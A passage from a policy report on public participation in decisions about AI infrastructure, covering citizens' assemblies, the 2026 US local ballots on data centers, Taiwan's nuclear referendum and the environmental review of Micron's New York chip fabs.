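The first sitting, in July 2025, provides context for interpreting such a result. It had 85 members and lasted three days. More than 1,000 people applied, and the organizers chose members from these applicants by a lottery weighted by traits such as age, region, income and ethnicity. The application form did not include political opinion. The organizers had convened the sitting to demand change on wealth inequality, climate breakdown and what they described as genocide, and over 85% of members agreed on priorities that included taxing wealth and cutting ties with Israel.

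A cross-section of Britons might reach those conclusions after three days of evidence, but so, probably, would a group drawn from applicants who mostly sympathized with the campaign already. Demographic weighting can't correct for that. The organizers could have asked applicants how they voted and balanced the group accordingly. No government had commissioned the charter, so none had promised to answer it.

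### A stakeholder assembly in Edinburgh

The Edinburgh Data and AI Exchange of March 26, 2026 dealt with computing power more directly than any of these events. However, it was a stakeholder assembly. Most of its 99 participants attended because of their work in government, the health service, finance, universities or civil society, though some members of the wider public also took part.

The University of Edinburgh's *Governing the Future* (2026) describes a day of three sessions, on infrastructure, uses of AI, and ethics and governance. After hearing speakers, participants discussed prompts at 13 tables, first in pairs and then all together. Each table wrote three policy actions on cards, and facilitators grouped the cards on a wall and marked duplicates to see where agreement was greatest. The university then drew up 16 recommendations, which it presents as its own but shaped by the discussion.

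Two of them are that every new commercial data center in Scotland should set up a community benefit trust, as wind and solar farms often do, and that the public should get clear figures on data centers' water use, energy sources and carbon emissions. Others concern public computing. Participants wanted the government to plan supercomputers over decades, as it plans roads and energy grids, and cited fifty-year transport commitments as the benchmark. The comparison is limited because a supercomputer is usually out of date within ten years, while an electrified railway lasts for generations.

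The event's most prominent recommendation was a standing citizens' assembly on AI, with the University of Edinburgh as its institutional partner. Another recommendation was long-term funding for the national supercomputer, which the university hosts. At least 10 of the 13 speakers were university staff. The university emphasizes that several tables independently called for the standing assembly, but they had all heard the same speakers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

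An outside check on the briefing would help, even with simple figures. According to the university, Britain's current national supercomputer has delivered £4.3 billion to the economy for a total project spend of about £105 million, a return of £8.30 for every pound. But dividing £4.3 billion by £105 million gives about £41 for every pound. There may be a good explanation, such as a wider definition of cost in the official calculation, but a panel deciding whether to pay for the next machine would need to hear it.

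The recommendations are the considered views of well-informed people, many of whom work with AI or public data, and they aren't wrong just because the university would benefit from some of them. But a minister can't learn from them what Scottish residents would accept, as the event's own call for a citizens' assembly implies.

### Two ways to move an asteroid

In November 2014, NASA sponsored two public forums that dealt more directly with engineering than any of the events above. The agency wanted to bring a small asteroid, or a piece of a larger one, into orbit around the Moon, where astronauts could visit it. In Option A, a robotic spacecraft would capture a whole asteroid, up to about ten meters across, in a giant bag. In Option B, it would take a boulder a few meters wide from the surface of a much larger asteroid.

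ECAST, a network of universities, science museums and policy groups, ran the two one-day forums in Phoenix and Boston, each with slightly fewer than 100 participants. The organizers chose demographically varied groups from the people who applied, so the participants were not a random sample of the population. ECAST prepared the background material with NASA, whose mission was under discussion. Besides the two options, participants considered how to detect and deflect dangerous asteroids and how to get people to Mars.

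The task suited a lay group because NASA's engineers had already established that both options were feasible. Option A was simpler and about $100 million cheaper. Option B let the spacecraft choose among several boulders and would test more of the techniques needed for later missions. Participants could judge whether the extra practice was worth the extra money without having to calculate orbits.

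Participants reportedly leaned toward the boulder, and NASA chose it in March 2015. The forums may not have affected the decision. NASA's managers gave technical reasons for it, and with only two options, even a random choice would match the public's preference half the time. The Trump administration cancelled the mission in 2017, before anything had flown.

None of the events in this section had a control group, but a single case can still show that something is possible. If people with no training in engineering compare two spacecraft plans and give relevant reasons for preferring one, that one example is enough to prove that lay people can do this. A case can also expose a fault in the procedure, as happened in Brussels when the juror pointed out the missing question.

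The forum can't show how often other groups would do as well, or what the same people would have preferred without the briefing. Holding it in two cities helps a little, because if separate groups reach the same view from the same material, one forceful participant is unlikely to be the cause. A slant in the material would still have affected both groups.

### The French climate convention

The best-known example of how a government treats an assembly's proposals is from France. In 2019, after the "yellow vest" protests against a rise in fuel tax, President Emmanuel Macron agreed to convene a citizens' convention on climate. Recruiters called about 250,000 phone numbers and selected 150 people who together resembled the population in sex, age, education, occupation and region. They met in seven sessions, mostly long weekends, between October 2019 and June 2020, and received about €86 a day,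 the same rate as court jurors.

A governance committee chose most of the speakers. Its two chairs were Laurence Tubiana, who had helped negotiate the Paris climate agreement, and Thierry Pech, who ran a center-left think tank. A group of specialists advised the citizens as they worked, and lawyers helped turn their ideas into legal language. This was much more support than a jury in Brussels or a three-hour meeting in Cardiff could offer, but it also gave the advisers many chances to influence the text.

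The government asked the citizens how France could cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. They had considerable freedom in choosing policies, and used some of it to avoid contentious subjects. They did not propose raising the carbon tax, which many economists would have put first, and they did not address nuclear power. In the final vote they approved 149 proposals and rejected one, for a 28-hour working week.

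Macron had promised to send the proposals "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations. In June 2020 he accepted 146 and refused three. Many of those he accepted became weaker as they were written into law.

| Subject | What the citizens proposed | What the government or parliament did |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic flights | End them where a train takes under four hours | Ended them where a train takes under two and a half hours, with exceptions |
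| Heavy cars | A tax on cars above 1,400 kg | A tax on cars above 1,800 kg |
| Home insulation | Compulsory renovation for all owners by 2040 | A gradual ban on letting the least efficient homes |
| Advertising | A ban for the most polluting products | A ban for fossil fuels |
| Serious environmental damage | A new crime of ecocide | A lesser offense with the same name |
| Motorway speed limit | 110 km/h | Refused |
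| Dividends | A 4% tax to pay for the transition | Refused |

Counts of how many proposals succeeded vary widely. In March 2021 the environmental news site Reporterre found that the government had adopted only about 10% unchanged (roughly 15 of the 149), while ministers claimed that they had taken up around 100, wholly or in part. Both could be right, since 15 unchanged proposals and 85 altered ones would make 100. The disagreement is mostly over whether altered proposals count as successes. For example, France now bans some short flights, but the ban does not match the citizens' list.

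Several other choices affect the count. Some proposals needed a law, while others needed only a decree, a budget line or a position in European negotiations, so the climate law of August 2021 is only part of the record. The date of the count also matters, because parliament was still amending that law when Reporterre published its figure. Some counts use 149 proposals as the total, while others use the 146 that Macron accepted. A proposal could also contain several measures, and the government might adopt only one of them.

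The citizens met again in February 2021 and gave the government an average score of 3.3 out of 10 for how well it had taken their proposals into account.

These counts give every proposal equal weight, though compulsory renovation of the country's homes would have saved far more carbon than a rule on advertising. A better measure of the effect on emissions would estimate the savings from each proposal and add up those kept in the final measures. Even that total would include savings from measures the government might have taken without the convention.

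Macron also promised more than he could deliver, since a president can send a bill to parliament but cannot stop parliament from amending it. On the scale that Ovadya and colleagues proposed, he offered something like L2, a decision that stands unless vetoed, but delivered L1, which is only advice. A county board that convened an assembly on a data center could make a more limited promise and keep it. It could agree to vote on each recommendation by a fixed date, publish its reasons for any change, and say at the start which matters are for the state regulator to decide, such as the terms of the power supply.

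## Local ballots on data centers and a national vote on power supply

A ballot can decide a question directly, whereas a citizens' assembly needs an official to act on its advice. In 2026, Americans in dozens of towns used ballots to decide on data centers. *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot* (Bonatesta, 2026), a summary for Ballotpedia, which catalogs American elections, reports that voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on November 3 and favored limits in 40 of them. A National Law Review briefing for developers and investors gives the same totals.

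### Why the counts differ

Many news reports used a higher count of 45 measures from Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), a tracker compiled from Ballotpedia, county election offices and local reporting. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) reports that 44 of the 45 went against data centers.

The difference probably comes from Maine. *AI data centers are on the ballot in 10 states tomorrow* (Tom's Guide, 2026) gives Ballotpedia's count by state, which includes four measures in Maine. *Voters in 10 States Can Block AI Data Centers in Their Communities* (Common Dreams, 2026), which relied on Redbud, lists eight Maine towns. The four extra towns would account for the whole difference.

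A third figure, 50, covers all of 2026. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026) counts the 41 votes in November, six earlier ones, and three that were still to come. *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026), citing Ballotpedia's scorecard, reports that voters had decided 47 of the 50 by November 4 and favored limits in 46.

Of the 41 measures Ballotpedia counted, 28 would restrict data centers if passed, and 13 would permit or endorse them. Voters approved 27 of the 28 and rejected all 13. A common worry about ballot wording is that people vote yes out of habit or no out of confusion, but if most voters had done so, the two groups of measures would not both have gone against data centers.

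These towns are not a random sample. Capital B reports that more than half of the measures began as citizen initiatives, which take organized opponents. But the towns that voted may not have been much more hostile to data centers than the rest of the country. Capital B puts the vote against data centers across all the measures at 77%, and MeteoWeb's *Data center, l'America vota contro i colossi tecnologici* (2026) reports that 76% of respondents in national exit polls opposed a new one in their own community.

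### Bans, caps and pauses

The New Republic's headline *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) is misleading, since Bonatesta classes five of the 27 restrictive measures that passed as full bans and 12 as partial bans. The table groups some of the November measures by what they do, based mostly on Common Dreams' descriptions.

| Type of measure | Where | Effect |
|---|---|---|
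| Full ban | Alhambra, California; Edgewater, Florida; Hubbard, Ohio | No new data centers |
| Cap on power | Sunbury, Defiance, Conneaut and Oregon, Ohio | No data centers above 25 MW |
| Cap on power and water | Emporia and El Dorado, Kansas | No data centers above 10 MW or 100,000 gallons of water a day |
| Cap on floor area | North Berwick, Maine | No data centers of 25,000 square feet or more |
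| Long pause | Ottawa, Kansas | No data centers above 25 MW for 10 years |
| Moratorium | Eliot, Freedom, Peru and Wiscasset, Maine | A temporary halt for data centers of any size |
| Required public vote | Grove City, Ohio | Large developments need voters' approval |
| Permission refused | Boulder City, Nevada | An area of public land stays closed to data centers |
| Advisory question | Seven places in Illinois; Downe Township, New Jersey | None in law |

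Press reports differ on which Ohio measures were bans. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists Upper Sandusky and Urbana among the outright bans. But Upper Sandusky's measure applies only above 25 MW, and Common Dreams describes an exception in Urbana for certain facilities below 7.5 MW.

The 25 MW cap appears so often largely because one group promoted it. Conserve Ohio, a political committee founded by a Republican and a left-leaning independent, helped put charter amendments against large data centers on the ballot in 10 towns, according to *Data Centers Are on the Ballot. Here Are the Races and Groups* (Clark, 2026). Its attorneys drafted the Upper Sandusky text, which prohibits data centers whose electrical demand or peak load exceeds 25 MW. Because the towns did not each choose that number independently, its popularity is weak evidence that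 it is the right limit.

According to National Law Review, a limit of 20 to 25 MW roughly separates what the public considers a normal data center from a hyperscale campus, the kind the largest cloud companies build and AI developers use to train their biggest models. Critics reply that the number has no clear technical basis, is difficult to measure and may be lower than the point at which utilities treat a customer as large. A developer could also get around a badly written cap by building several 24 MW data centers next to each other. Conserve Ohio's proposed statewide ban would count aggregate demand, which should make this harder.

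### How a question gets on the ballot

Citizens can usually force a vote in one of two ways. MultiState explains that an initiative proposes a new policy, while a referendum lets voters overturn something lawmakers have already passed. Both require signatures, and small errors can invalidate a petition.

A mistake about the signature requirement nearly kept a measure off the ballot in Upper Sandusky. The organizers first heard that they needed 155 valid signatures, and officials accepted 192 of the 301 they submitted, but it then emerged that the city charter required 212. With hours left before the deadline, they collected 50 more, of which 37 counted, and qualified by 17, according to Alaska Native News' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping From Angry and Organized*. More than 76% of voters then approved the measure.

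Other petitions never got that far. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* describes several as of April:

- In Marana, Arizona, the town clerk rejected about 2,800 signatures because the petitions lacked legal descriptions of the land.
- In Joplin, Missouri, organizers collected about 2,800 signatures and needed 5,000.
- In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that the city's tax incentives for a data center were not open to a referendum at all.
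- In Mason, Michigan, the council repealed the ordinance that petitioners were challenging. The mayor explained that the council could then pass a new one immediately, whereas waiting for the vote would have suspended the old one for five months.

The 40 results out of 41 therefore exclude places where officials or courts prevented a vote and places where opponents couldn't find enough supporters.

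Voters decided a few measures before November. In April, Port Washington, Wisconsin, voted 2,710 to 1,371 to require public approval of special tax districts worth more than $10 million. Cities use these districts to help pay for developments such as data centers. Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026) calls the measure the first of its kind. In June, Monterey Park, California, voted 86% to 14% to ban data centers, stopping at least one project that was nearly ready to build, according to CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026).

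### Harwood, North Dakota

Harwood, a town of about 900 people near Fargo, was the only place where the November 3 vote favored the industry. In August 2025, the developer Applied Digital announced a $3 billion, 280 MW AI data center on the edge of town. McDonald (2025) reported in *Proposed Harwood data center presentation draws opposition* that more than 100 people came to the first public meeting, on August 25, where Mayor Blake Hankey stressed that the town had not agreed to anything. The council approved the project in September, and construction began the same month.

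Michael Swartz, a software developer who has lived in Harwood for nearly 20 years, said construction began 21 days after the project was announced. Hankey had signed a nondisclosure agreement with the company. He told Business Insider he didn't regret it, because otherwise the project would almost certainly have gone to Fargo and Harwood would have received no taxes from it, according to Digi24's *Singurul oraș din SUA care a spus „da" centrelor de date AI*.

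Harwood may have had more time to bargain than its mayor believed. Thornton and Ford reported for Bloomberg that Fargo's mayor at the time said Applied Digital had already turned away from Fargo because of the city's building and franchise fees.

Swartz's group, Voices of Harwood, drafted an amendment to the town charter that would require independent reviews and public hearings for large industrial projects. In August 2026 the group gathered 91 signatures in three days, more than twice the 40 it needed. The amendment would not have stopped the data center already under construction, but it would have covered later expansions, and the company has room for them on its 900-acre site.

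The measure lost by 325 votes to 105. If everyone who signed the petition voted for it, the campaign won over only 14 more people between August and November.

The amendment's drafting probably hurt it. It applied to any sufficiently large industrial project, which let opponents present it as a threat to business in general. Hankey called its language imprecise and parts of it too expensive for a small town. According to Freedom Bunker's *Out Of 45 Data Center Votes Across America, Exactly One Went The* (2026), Swartz told Fortune that the ballot wording differed significantly from what his group had submitted. He told Bloomberg that, given the town's description of the measure, "even I would've voted no".

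The timing also worked against the measure. By the time of the vote, construction had been under way for more than a year, and Harwood was expecting about $1.65 million a year in property tax, six times its total for 2024, according to Blueconomy's *Harwood, l'unica città americana che ha detto sì ai data center*. A councilman warned that if the measure passed, Applied Digital might try to remove its land from the town, along with the tax revenue. Supporters were asking people to risk this expected revenue for a say over projects that nobody had yet proposed.

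The role of money is less clear. The regional chamber of commerce circulated a claim that the measure would cost taxpayers an extra $300,000 to $544,000, or roughly $330 to $600 per resident. Swartz paid for much of his campaign himself, but he said the chamber matched his mailers one for one. That isn't overwhelming spending, and the mayor's opposition may have mattered more.

Some residents looked into the project and decided it was good for the town. Blueconomy reports that Mark Kerkvliet, a resident for 40 years, asked the local electricity cooperative whether the data center would raise bills. The cooperative said it would not, and he voted against the measure, though he says he doesn't like data centers or AI. No one can tell from 430 votes how many people reasoned as he did and how many were put off by the wording. The result was not a vote for data centers in general, and Hankey himself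 said the measure wasn't a referendum on them.

### The bonds in Clarksville, Arkansas

On December 1, voters in a second town, Clarksville, Arkansas, sided with a data center developer. The city council had unanimously approved two ordinances to help finance a $6.6 billion project that Serverfarm was building there, and opponents collected signatures to put both to a vote. About 65% of some 1,006 voters approved them, according to Arkansas Advocate's *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town* (2026).

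The ordinances let the city issue up to $50 billion in bonds for equipment and $5 billion for land and buildings. They also cut the project's property taxes by 65% for 30 years. The company, not the city, has to repay the bonds. The bond limit is more than eight times the cost of the project, perhaps because the company would replace its computers several times in 30 years.

Debra Hobbs, a former state legislator who helped organize the petition, wanted the city to renegotiate because she thought it was giving away too much, but voters could only accept or reject the tax cut on offer. She believes Serverfarm's local spending, including $150,000 for the school district, helped it win. The local state representative, Aaron Pilkington, thinks residents changed their minds after talking to neighbors, officials and the company.

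In both Clarksville and Harwood, builders were already at work when people voted. The South Koreans who chose to finish two partly built reactors were in a similar position. Two towns are too few to establish a rule, but opponents of a data center would be wise to get their measure on the ballot before construction starts.

### What officials and campaigners want

Officials who welcome data centers mostly cite the benefits to the town's finances. Pilkington expects more than 200 permanent jobs in Clarksville and direct support for the city, the county and the hospital. Applied Digital also promises about 200 jobs in Harwood, a large number for a town of 900. Both projects would create few jobs for the money invested (about $33 million per job in Clarksville and $15 million in Harwood), so tax revenue may matter more than employment. Officials also point out that if their town refuses a data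 center, a neighboring town may accept it.

Campaigners object to the noise and to the effects on electricity bills, water and farmland. Jessica Baker of Conserve Ohio told Reuters that many residents would not want a data center nearby even if it generated its own power, because of the health risks of gas turbines (CNA, *AI data center boom faces backlash at US ballot box*, 2026). Campaigners also object to how officials make decisions. Capital B reports that companies have used nondisclosure agreements to keep residents from learning about projects, and that campaigners in Black communities see data centers as the latest industry to pollute near them without asking.

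The two sides disagree less about process than their slogans suggest. National Law Review advises developers to approach communities early and offer clear benefits, which is what many campaigners say they wanted. But better consultation would not satisfy people who oppose the data center itself, and a company that has to build quickly may not want to wait for it.

Both sides also complain about money. Data Center Resistance, an advocacy group, claims that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. According to Clark, the advertising tracker AdImpact found about $173 million in election advertising on data centers, almost all of it negative. The two figures may cover different races, since much of the advertising was for candidates. If the 100-to-1 claim is even roughly right, the companies' spending achieved very little.

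### What the votes can stop

At least nine of the November measures were advisory and did not directly stop any project. The binding ones mostly affect future projects because state law often gives developers **vested rights**, which protect a project from new rules once it has final approval or, in some states, once construction has begun. For this reason, National Law Review advises developers to check their approval dates.

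Sunbury will probably be the clearest test. Amazon planned a $2 billion campus there, and more than 78% of voters approved the 25 MW cap. Amazon had not intended to start building until 2028, and a city moratorium had already put the project on hold. The company would not tell Reuters whether the votes would change its plans.

States can also intervene, because a local government has only the powers its state gives it, and a legislature can usually limit local control over zoning. Courts may also strike down individual measures. In Maine, the governor vetoed a statewide pause on data centers of 20 MW or more, but at least 21 municipalities had adopted their own restrictions before November.

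Where a ban holds, the developer may build elsewhere. The United States has about 39,000 counties, cities and townships, and 38 of them voted on data centers in November. Baron Fung, an analyst at the research firm Dell'Oro, expects companies to move projects rather than abandon them. Applied Digital had already moved one from Fargo to Harwood. In February, Clark and Halsey (2026) argued in *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter* that connecting to the power grid was a bigger obstacle than local approval. The largest companies prefer to expand their existing campuses, so local opposition would most affect smaller companies looking for new sites.

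The reported figure of 2.3 gigawatts (GW) of delayed capacity is not a reliable estimate of what local opposition has stopped. It comes from Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections*, which reports that more than 300 local bans have delayed only three projects and that 38 GW should come online by 2027, but gives no source for these numbers. The National League of Cities found only 76 local governments that had attempted a ban or moratorium, although the true number is probably higher, according to Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026). Three delayed projects also seems too few, since Clark and Halsey cite a Heatmap News count of 25 data center closures in 2025, up from six the year before. The counts might be compatible if most of those projects ended because of protests rather than formal bans.

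Total data center capacity under construction in the United States rose by 48% between December 2025 and June 2026, according to figures from the property firm Cushman & Wakefield reported by Reuters. Earlier opposition had therefore not slowed the industry much. The figures predate the November measures, whose effects may take years to appear because they apply mostly to projects that companies have not started.

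National Law Review notes that data centers with approvals and power already in place are becoming more valuable because new competitors will find it harder to build. A town that votes against the industry could therefore raise the value of its existing data centers.

A local ban is also a weak way to control electricity bills. Ohio belongs to PJM, a regional electricity market that also serves New Jersey, Pennsylvania, Virginia and other states. PJM's independent monitor has identified data centers as a primary cause of higher charges for reserving power capacity, and customers across the region share those charges. If Amazon moved its campus from Sunbury to another town in the same market, Sunbury residents would avoid the noise and the loss of land but could still pay part of the cost of the campus's extra demand. Voters who care most about their bills would need a state or regional grid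 decision.

### Taiwan's vote on the Maanshan nuclear plant

Taiwan held a national vote on August 23, 2025, on whether to restart the Maanshan nuclear plant once the authorities had confirmed that it was safe. The plant's second reactor, the last one operating in Taiwan, had closed that May when its license expired.

Chip manufacturing was part of the referendum debate. TSMC alone uses close to a tenth of Taiwan's electricity, and the growth of AI will increase its needs. The opposition parties behind the referendum argued that industry needed a stable power supply and that Taiwan, which imports nearly all its fuel, would be more secure with nuclear power. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spoke in favor of nuclear energy while visiting Taipei the day before the vote. Opponents, including the governing party, cited the risk of earthquakes and the lack of a permanent site for nuclear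 waste.

About 4.34 million people voted yes and 1.51 million voted no, so 74% of valid votes were in favor. The referendum still failed. Taiwanese law sets two conditions:

yes votes > no votes

yes votes ≥ 25% of eligible voters

With about 20 million eligible voters, the second condition required 5 million yes votes, and the referendum fell roughly 660,000 short. Turnout was just under 30%, so about 85% of voters would have had to vote yes to meet the condition. With 74% in favor, a turnout of about 34% would have been enough.

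The date made a large difference. In 2018, a referendum against the government's plan to phase out nuclear power took place on the same day as local elections. Only 59% voted yes, but turnout was nearly 55%, and the 5.9 million yes votes easily met the requirement. The 2025 referendum had a bigger majority but failed because it did not coincide with a general election, although some districts were also voting on whether to recall their legislators.

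A minimum like this protects the public from a decision by a small, motivated group. Clarksville had no such rule, and about 650 yes votes were enough to approve $55 billion in bonds in a city of some 9,400 people. But a minimum also gives staying home the same effect as voting no, whatever the person thinks. The 70% of Taiwanese who didn't vote shouldn't be counted as opponents of nuclear power.

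It is equally hard to interpret the yes votes as support for chip factories. The ballot question covered only the plant, and voters could have favored a restart because of electricity prices, a possible blockade by China or loyalty to an opposition party. A restart remained possible after the referendum failed. Parliament had changed the law in May 2025 to let operators of old reactors apply for longer licenses, and the state utility, Taipower, continued to study a restart after the vote.

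## Public comment on chip factories and export rules

Residents of Clay, a town near Syracuse, New York, had no vote on the four memory-chip fabs that Micron is building there. They could read about the project's likely effects, send in comments, and sue if the authorities skipped a legally required step. The public has much less say over chip export rules. The agency in charge may write a rule without inviting public comment, and commenters whose objections it ignores usually can't sue.

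### Micron's four fabs

Two laws required a review of the project. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) applies when a federal agency pays for or approves something large, and Micron was to receive a federal chip subsidy. New York's State Environmental Quality Review Act covers state and local decisions. If the harm could be significant, the agency in charge needs an environmental impact statement, which describes the probable damage, the alternatives and the ways to limit the harm. Both laws require agencies to study the damage, but only New York's also requires them to reduce it as far as practicable.

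The fullest account of the Clay review is the *Verified Petition* (2026) that Neighbors for a Better Micron and Jobs to Move America filed to challenge it in court. The first is a group of nearby residents, and the second campaigns for public spending to produce good jobs and protect public health. Because the petition is one side's argument, its dates and page counts are more reliable than its judgments.

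| Stage | When | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Public comments on what the impact statement should cover | September 14 to October 31, 2023 | 47 days |
| Micron writes the draft | December 2023 to December 2024 | About a year |
| The county agency checks the draft | December 2024 to June 2025 | About six months |
| Public comments on the draft | June 25 to August 11, 2025 | 47 days |
| The final statement is ready and adopted | By November 12, 2025 | Three months |

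The US Department of Commerce approved the subsidy payments on December 16, 2025, according to NIST's *The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) and the CHIPS Act*. The review took 27 months, including about three months for the two comment periods.

The draft and its supporting volumes totaled about 22,000 pages, so reading everything before the deadline would have meant reading about 470 pages a day. More than 1,600 people signed a petition asking for 120 days to comment and more hearings, but the county agency kept its deadline. The extra 73 days would have moved the January 2026 groundbreaking to about the end of March, a short delay for a project that will take about 16 years to build.

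Organized groups divided up the reading. Jobs to Move America (2025) submitted a 127-page comment that drew on specialists in wetlands, flooding and hazardous waste. Sierra Club's *Micron's NY Semiconductor Complex Must Address Pollution Impacts* (2025) describes a 37-page letter from its New York chapter. Residents could also speak at hearings in a local high school on July 24, where officials heard mixed reactions, according to NCC News (2025).

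The Onondaga County Industrial Development Agency, which led the state review, had other interests in the project. It exists to attract industry, apparently owned most of the site, and was considering Micron's application for financial assistance. CNYBJ, a regional business newspaper, reports that the agency, the Commerce Department and Micron prepared the draft together. It also quotes the county executive, Ryan McMahon, predicting that public input would lead to a statement that "certainly will clear the way to begin the project". His prediction was correct, but it is unlikely to have encouraged people who hoped to change the outcome.

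### What the comments changed

The two groups that sued count 1,270 comments from more than 1,000 commenters, including government agencies, the Onondaga Nation, environmental organizations and residents. Jobs to Move America's *Over 600 Comments Submitted to Federal, Local Agencies on Micron's Environmental Impact* (2025) gave about half as many when the comment period closed, possibly because the group had only an early count. Commenters often raised wetlands, chemical pollution, traffic, noise, and water and energy use. Many also wanted firmer promises about jobs and other economic benefits.

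The clearest change concerned PFAS, long-lasting chemicals that chipmakers use and that scientists have linked to cancer and other illnesses. Many commenters complained that the draft gave too little detail about them, and the final statement included a new appendix on how Micron would use, handle and treat them. Even the petitioners attribute the appendix to those complaints. But they say that it doesn't name the compounds or give their quantities, and that limits on the plant's discharges would have to come from later permits.

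The final statement also added a draft plan for controlling stormwater and a draft analysis of the project under New York's climate law. Comments on the draft may have hastened both, but the 2023 document that set the scope of the review already required Micron to provide them. The state's Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC) had asked for the climate analysis in a comment while that scope was being set. An early comment from an agency that will later issue permits may therefore have more effect than hundreds of later comments from residents.

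All three additions arrived after the comment period had closed, so the public could not comment on them during the review. This is hard to avoid completely, because reopening the comment period for every improvement could prolong a review indefinitely and would discourage agencies from making changes. Agencies can issue a supplemental statement when new information is significant enough, and the petitioners argue that the PFAS material met that standard.

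The project went ahead in the form that the agencies preferred. It will destroy roughly 200 acres of protected wetlands, nearly half of those on Micron's sites. The county agency had asked for the alternatives to include a smaller version. According to NIST's *Micron Semiconductor Manufacturing Project, Clay, NY, Draft Environmental Impact Statement*, Micron forecasts the market for memory, based partly on the growth of AI, and uses that to calculate how many wafers it must make and how much factory space it needs. A commenter who favored the smaller version would probably have had to dispute this business plan, and few residents could say whether the forecast was too high.

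Federal agencies had more influence over the wetlands than residents did. In a briefing on the project, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2025) reports that it told the Army Corps of Engineers in 2024 to expect "substantial and unacceptable impacts to aquatic resources of national importance". That formal phrase lets EPA take a dispute over a wetlands permit to the Army's leadership. By October 2024, EPA had also reviewed three chapters of the impact statement, eight months before the public saw any of it.

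Micron had to reply, and the sixth version of its *USACE/NYSDEC Joint Permit Application* (2025) contains responses to EPA, the US Fish and Wildlife Service and the Onondaga Nation. The final impact statement includes six plans to compensate for damage to wetlands and streams. EPA's request for more information on compensation probably contributed to these plans, though the law would have required compensation anyway.

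### From comments to lawsuits

The two groups filed their petition on January 16, 2026, the day Micron broke ground. They asked the court to annul the county agency's adoption of the final statement and the permits that relied on it. *As officials celebrate Micron's groundbreaking* (Abbott, 2026) quotes Bonita Siegel, the leader of the neighbors' group, as saying they wanted more time and a company that was open about its plans.

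They sued again on July 31, according to TechSpot's *Lawsuit claims Micron's $100 billion New York chip fab* (2026). Their lawyer argues that DEC issued a wastewater permit before knowing which pollutants the water would contain. If that's correct, officials deferred the PFAS question from the impact statement to the permits, then issued a permit without answering it. Neither DEC nor Micron had commented on the lawsuits when WRVO's *Lawsuit aims to force Micron to add more environmental protections* (2026) appeared in August. By then construction was several months ahead of schedule.

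Comments on an impact statement therefore matter partly because they can be used in court. A group that objected in writing can show a judge what the agency knew and failed to address. But a court reviewing a permit checks whether officials followed the law, not whether the fabs are a good idea. It is also harder to win much from a lawsuit once construction is under way, because a judge may hesitate to stop a factory that thousands of people are already building.

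### Community benefits agreements

The roughly 90 members of the neighbors' group don't want to stop Micron's project. Christine Herrman, who lives half a mile away, told WRVO that she had heard many vague promises and wanted "hard agreements" that the company would not poison the air and water.

A community benefits agreement is a contract in which a developer promises specific benefits to local groups, which usually promise in return to support the project or at least not to fight it. In 2001, the developer of an entertainment district around the Staples Center in Los Angeles accepted targets for local hiring, wages and affordable housing, and agreed to pay for parks. In exchange, a coalition of community groups and unions supported the project. Unlike a public comment, a contract can bind the company, and whoever signed it can sue if the company breaks it.

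In a comment on the federal chip subsidies, BlueGreen Alliance (2024), a partnership of unions and environmental groups, asked the Commerce Department to make sure recipients used such agreements. In Clay, the petitioners complain that Micron's Community Investment Fund has no known standards and that the company has made no commitment to hire locally. Pace reported in *Micron makes significant step in CNY project; commits to community support* (2026) that the company made further commitments to the community in July 2026, when it poured its first concrete. A fund can do a lot of good, but residents can't enforce a general promise of help. They would need amounts, dates and a named party with the right to complain.

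The groups that negotiate community benefits agreements choose themselves, and they may care more about union jobs than about the noise next door, or the reverse. A citizens' assembly could help by ranking the community's demands before the groups bargain with the developer. Timing also matters, because a company needs local support most before it has its permits. Micron already has many of its permits, so it has less to gain from signing an agreement.

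### The 2024 exemption from federal review

While the Clay review was under way, Congress exempted some other fabs from federal review. President Biden signed the Building Chips in America Act on October 2, 2024, according to the White House's *Bill Signed* (2024). NEPA covers only "major federal actions", and the law removes certain subsidy decisions from that category. TechSpot lists the conditions as starting construction before the end of 2024 and a cap on federal loans. Micron broke ground more than a year after that deadline and went through the full federal review.

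Democrat Mark Kelly and Republican Ted Cruz sponsored the bill. It passed the Senate unanimously and the House by 257 votes to 125, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Federally funded US chip fabs to be exempt from NEPA environmental reviews*. Broadband Breakfast reports that House leaders used a fast procedure that requires support from two thirds of those voting. The bill therefore passed with only two votes to spare.

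Supporters mostly argued that environmental reviews would delay fabs. The Semiconductor Industry Association warned that reviews could take years without much additional benefit to the environment, according to the World Economic Forum's *What's in the new Building Chips in America Act* (2024). Many companies had announced fabs before the subsidies existed, and under the old rules, accepting the money would have triggered a review of each project. *Building Chips in America Act* (2024), from Senator Kelly's office, maintains that the laws protecting air and water remain in place. A fab still needs pollution permits, as well as a federal permit if it fills protected wetlands.

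Critics of the bill doubted that there was a delay to fix. Representative Frank Pallone called it a solution to a problem that didn't exist, and two other senior Democrats cited testimony by Biden's commerce secretary that the reviews were moving quickly (The Washington Times, 2024). Environmental groups asked Biden to veto it. They worried most about toxic chemicals such as PFAS, which a community might not hear about without a review.

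The Clay timetable partly supports both sides. The industry is right that more than two years is a long time to wait for a subsidy decision, but public consultation took only about three of the 27 months. Micron took a year to write the draft, and the county agency took another six months to check it. Congress could have set deadlines for those stages and kept the comment periods.

How much residents lose from the exemption depends on where they live. New York would still have required an impact statement and public comments even if Micron had qualified for it. Texas, Arizona and Ohio, where companies are building some of the largest new fabs, have no general law requiring such a statement. Residents there would have to rely on separate hearings on air, water and zoning permits, and nobody would have to describe the project's effects in one place.

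### Why export rules can skip public comment

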